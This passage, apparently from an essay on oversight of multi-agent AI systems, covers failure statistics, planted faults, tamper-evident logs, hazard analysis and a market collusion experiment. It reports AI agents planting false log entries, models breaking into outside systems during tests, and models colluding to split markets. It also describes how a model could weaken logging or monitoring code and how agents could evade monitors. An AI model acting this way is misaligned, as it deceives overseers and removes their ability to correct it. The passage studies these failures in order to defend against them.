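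Outside reviewers have mostly agreed with the ratings. METR (2026) accepted the rating for Opus 4.6 but found several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It was more confident in the rating because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the August argument using only Anthropic's own report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. Anthropic shared extensive private data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's threshold for an early warning.

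### How much a clean record proves

Weeks without an incident are good evidence against common failures but weak evidence against rare ones. Suppose a system fails on each task with probability *p*. The chance that it completes *n* tasks without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper limit of about 3/*n* on the failure rate, at 95% confidence, comes from setting this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

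The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for small *p* the answer is close to

*p* = 3/*n*

Supporting a claim of at most one failure in 100,000 tasks therefore takes about 300,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the total needed rises to about 474,000. The shop's system makes perhaps 20 changes a day, so 300,000 changes would take it 41 years.

The calculation assumes that testers notice every failure. If they notice only half, they need twice as many trials. Anthropic at first missed a case when it searched its records for times Claude had broken into outside systems during tests. According to its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a first scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents. The scan had left out a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access, and these contained a fourth.

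The trials must also be independent. If the shop makes 300,000 tests by rewording 3,000 tasks, and its system always handles the rewordings of a task alike, the tests count as only 3,000 trials and support a bound of one failure in 1,000. Contact between agents also makes trials less independent. In July one agent's discovery changed what hundreds of others did, so thousands of runs without incident before the first message would have been little evidence about the runs after it.

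Finally, the system must stay the same throughout the trials. The shop's orchestrator adds to its notes after every change, so the system changes slightly between the first trial and the last. Strictly speaking, the count starts again whenever the shop replaces a model. If it does so every three months, it never collects more than about 1,800 trials of one version, which support a bound of one failure in 600. Published ratings also go out of date as models change. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on LessWrong, points out that Anthropic's August report covers its models as of 15 July, before the release of Claude Opus 5.

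*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) adds that nobody can list in advance all the ways an agent might fail. Testers can't draw a random sample from situations they haven't thought of.

The shop can learn more from fewer trials by planting faults. Suppose it knows that one change in 100 contains a security gap. It inserts 300 known gaps into normal work, and either the reviewer or the person catches each one. The shop can then be 95% confident that the two checks together miss at most 1% of such gaps, and therefore that at most one change in 10,000 goes live with a gap. Showing this with ordinary changes would take 30,000 trials in which no gap got through. Planting faults also measures how often both checks fail on the same case. But the result holds only for gaps like the planted ones, and the shop has to make sure that no planted gap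 reaches customers.

### Handoffs with required fields

Measuring the risk doesn't lower it, and adding reviewers did not reliably help in the team experiments. A company that buys a finished model can change the information that components share, who keeps the records and what it tests, but it can't retrain the model with a method such as MONA.

A fixed form for handoffs would guard against gaps like the shop's missing login check. Each worker would have to list the checks its code performs, the checks it leaves to others, the rules it was given, the facts it found and their sources, and any unanswered objections. Ordinary software can reject a form with a blank field. It can also compare the workers' lists of checks and stop the release if, for example, the web page relies on a login check that no other component performs.

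The evidence for this remedy is indirect. Li and Wang recommended fixed contents for handoffs but did not test them. Shiyang Chen successfully fixed compaction by copying the standing rules back in, which in effect tested one required field. But rules are easy to preserve because the operator knows in advance that they matter. The form can't have a field for a fact that nobody expected to matter, so it still needs some free text.

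The software also can't check whether an entry is true. A worker could list a login check that its code doesn't perform, though the false entry would at least give the reviewer a definite statement to test. The forms make the message at every handoff longer, but designing them and revising them when the task changes is a larger burden.

### Records that agents cannot rewrite

Investigators of the July incident had to work with transcripts in which some agents had planted false entries. To prevent this, the surrounding software should record each action as it happens, and agents should have no way to edit the record. Tomašev and colleagues propose a log that software can only add to. Each entry contains a short code calculated from the entry before it, so anyone who alters an old entry must also change every later code.

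Such a log makes later tampering visible. It doesn't show that an agent's stated reasons were honest, and it misses anything the software never recorded. Barrett and colleagues describe how a misaligned model that helps maintain a company's computers could add a small exception to the logging rules. Nobody would find the resulting gap by reading the log.

Someone also has to read the log and, for compound systems, compare what different components did. After finding its fourth incident, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts, including subagent logs. A first scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. That is encouraging, but a search for internet access would not find two components that misled a reviewer inside the company.

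### Testing the assembled system

A safeguard can work when tested alone but not be running where the company needs it. Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, to block help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers did not run on any traffic from the platforms contractors use to rate the company's models. About 50,000 people had access. The classifiers could have passed every test run on them alone during that time. To find the fault, someone had to send a forbidden request through each route that people use.

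The strongest experimental support for testing the whole system comes from the sepsis teams, which were less likely than single models to run the complete program and fix the harm this revealed. For the same reason, the shop should run its login test, in which one customer requests another's orders, on the finished website as well as on the server function.

The number of possible systems grows quickly. If each of the shop's five components could run on any of three models, there would be 3⁵ = 243 versions, so the shop could test only those it intended to use. Tests of a complete system can also cause the harm they are meant to reveal. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to real systems.

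### Hazard analysis

Tests cover only the problems that somebody has thought to check for. Nancy Leveson's approach to safety engineering is a systematic way to find problems to check for. Analysts begin with an outcome they want to prevent. They draw the system as a set of control loops, in which each controller gives commands and receives information about their effects. For each command, they ask what would happen if the controller failed to give it, gave it when it shouldn't, gave it at the wrong time, or stopped it too early or late.

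At the shop, the person who approves releases is a controller, and one of their commands is "refuse". The drawing shows that all the person's information comes through the reviewer, so they would fail to refuse a leaking page if the reviewer's report didn't mention the leak. Analysts would find this problem without assuming that any component was faulty or had bad aims, and they could fix it by sending the login test results directly to the person.

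One of the routes to severe harm that Barrett and colleagues traced in this way requires no misaligned model. A company starts by letting AI write tests and documentation, sees good results, and reduces its supervision as it hands over more important work. Eventually its staff no longer understand their own software well enough to notice when something has gone wrong. The reviewers consider this highly plausible without strong oversight. They think it is less likely, but becoming more likely, that a misaligned model would loosen the scoring of a safety test and that a later, more capable model would then pass it.

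Their review shows that the method can find gaps in a published argument, but nobody compared the accident rates of systems built with and without such an analysis. The method is also slow. One round of criticism took four person-months, and a developer may release its next model before a second round.

### Four layers around a market of agents

A shop can draw all the control loops in its own system, but nobody can draw them for thousands of agents with different owners. Tomašev and colleagues propose that such agents trade in controlled markets with four layers of protection.

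| Layer | Example | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Market design | An agent deposits money before a high-risk task and forfeits it for negligence | Agents that profit by harming others |
| Agent safety | An authorised overseer can stop an agent and the work it has delegated | A faulty or hijacked agent |
| Monitoring | Overseers look for dangerous patterns, using criteria the agents can't see | New forms of collusion |
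| Regulation | The law makes owners liable, and insurers charge more for riskier agents | Harm for which no one agent is responsible |

The market would also charge for damage to shared resources. For example, an agent that fills a common database with near-copies of existing entries makes searching harder for everyone, so it would pay a higher fee than one that adds something new.

These protections have drawbacks. Cutting a market off from the outside world makes it safer but less useful. Safety checks make agents slower and more expensive, so careless competitors could drive out careful ones unless buyers will pay extra for certified agents. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that many of the measures don't exist yet.

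The arrangement is expected to be robust if its parts mostly fail for unrelated reasons, but measurements of how often models make the same mistakes give reason to doubt that they do. One weakness could affect three of the four layers if similar models run the agents, the automatic monitors, and the AI judges that decide whether an agent has kept its contract.

### Institutional AI

*Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) presents a working system based on part of this proposal. It argues that builders should make misconduct unprofitable for agents, as a regulator does for companies, rather than depend on agents' good intentions.

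The rules take the form of a public diagram, which they call a governance graph. An agent begins as "active" and can move to "warning", "fined" and "suspended", with routes back for good behaviour. One program, the Oracle, looks for violations in public data. Another, the Controller, imposes the penalty that the rules prescribe and records it in a log. The penalties deter a self-interested agent if

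chance of a penalty × size of the penalty ≥ extra profit from breaking the rule

If collusion brings in an extra $400 and the Oracle catches half of all cases, the penalty must be at least $800.

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in a companion paper, also called *Institutional AI*. Two models each ran a firm, and both firms made the same two products. In every round they chose how much of each to make, and prices fell as total output rose. They couldn't talk to each other, but both could see past output and prices. Earlier research had found that models in this position often divide the market, so that each firm dominates one product.

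The researchers used three models, alone and in mixed pairs, and ran 90 markets under each of three conditions. They scored collusion from 0 to 4 by how far the firms specialised and how concentrated each market became, compared with what competition would produce.

| Condition | Average collusion score | Markets with severe collusion | Average total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 3.1 | 50% | $79,800 |
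| Written ban | 3.0 | 44% | $76,700 |
| Monitoring and penalties | 1.8 | 6% | $66,800 |

A written ban had little effect, and the average score rose when GPT-5 Mini ran both firms. Monitoring and penalties lowered the average score in all six combinations of models, whether or not the two firms used the same model. This is much better evidence than most proposals for governing agents have, but three features of the experiment limit what we can conclude from it.

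The researchers measured success by specialisation and concentration, the same two quantities the Oracle looked for. The firms may have learned to avoid the pattern that brought fines while keeping prices high in some other way. Profits fell, which suggests that competition increased, but the fines themselves may explain part of the fall.

Firms under the third condition also received more guidance. Each received a notice of its status every round, and firms under review or penalty received advice to spread their output across both products. A fourth group with the notices but no fines would have shown how much the fines mattered.

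The threat of penalties alone did not keep order. The system took action in 81 of the 90 markets, issuing 427 fines and 303 warnings. Repeated correction is acceptable when the harm is a few rounds of high prices, but it would not protect customer records well because a fine doesn't undo a leak.

Pierucci and colleagues claim a further advantage for large groups. Checking every pair among 1,200 agents requires 719,400 checks, whereas a builder checks the rules once and then tracks 1,200 agents. The advantage holds only for misconduct that the rules already describe. A new kind of agent may find a new way to collude or gain more from a known one, and the builder would then have to check again whether the penalties are large enough.

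The two proposals differ on secrecy. Pierucci and colleagues want the rules to be public so that agents and auditors can predict the consequences. Tomašev and colleagues want to hide what triggers an intervention, because capable agents will learn to stay just below a known limit. The notices printed with the experiment fall between these positions, since they name the patterns the Oracle looks for but not its numerical limits. Tax authorities similarly publish the law but not their criteria for choosing whom to audit.

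Penalties also deter only an actor that still has something to lose. A firm in the experiment expected to keep earning profits, but a component with a bounded task has nothing left to pursue after it hands off its work. For short-lived components, it makes more sense to restrict what they can do and to penalise the company that runs them.

### Overseers that fail like the agents they watch

An AI overseer added to reduce risk may fail along with the agents it oversees. Barrett and colleagues note that AI systems are more likely than human employees to go wrong in the same way at the same time, and that they can produce more work than people can realistically review. Tomašev and colleagues accept that agents might manipulate the AI judges, or that a powerful group could take over the market's central systems. Anthropic has used Claude to search for Claude's misconduct, and its August report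 includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. Choosing an overseer from another model family helps only a little.

An overseer doesn't have to be a language model. The Oracle in the market experiment is an ordinary program that compares numbers with fixed limits. The software that rejects incomplete handoffs is equally simple, and so is a permission setting. An agent can't persuade or flatter such a program, and the program doesn't share a model's training. It has different weaknesses, since it detects only what its author specified and an agent may learn to stay within its limits. It therefore complements an AI reviewer better than a second AI reviewer would, but the builder should still plant faults to measure how often the program and the AI reviewer miss the same one.

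This reply fails if the agents can change the program. Barrett and colleagues warn that a model that writes a company's monitoring code could make it skip certain files. A reviewer used to good work from that model might approve the change. The shop should therefore deny its coding system permission to edit the log, the handoff checker or the tests for either.
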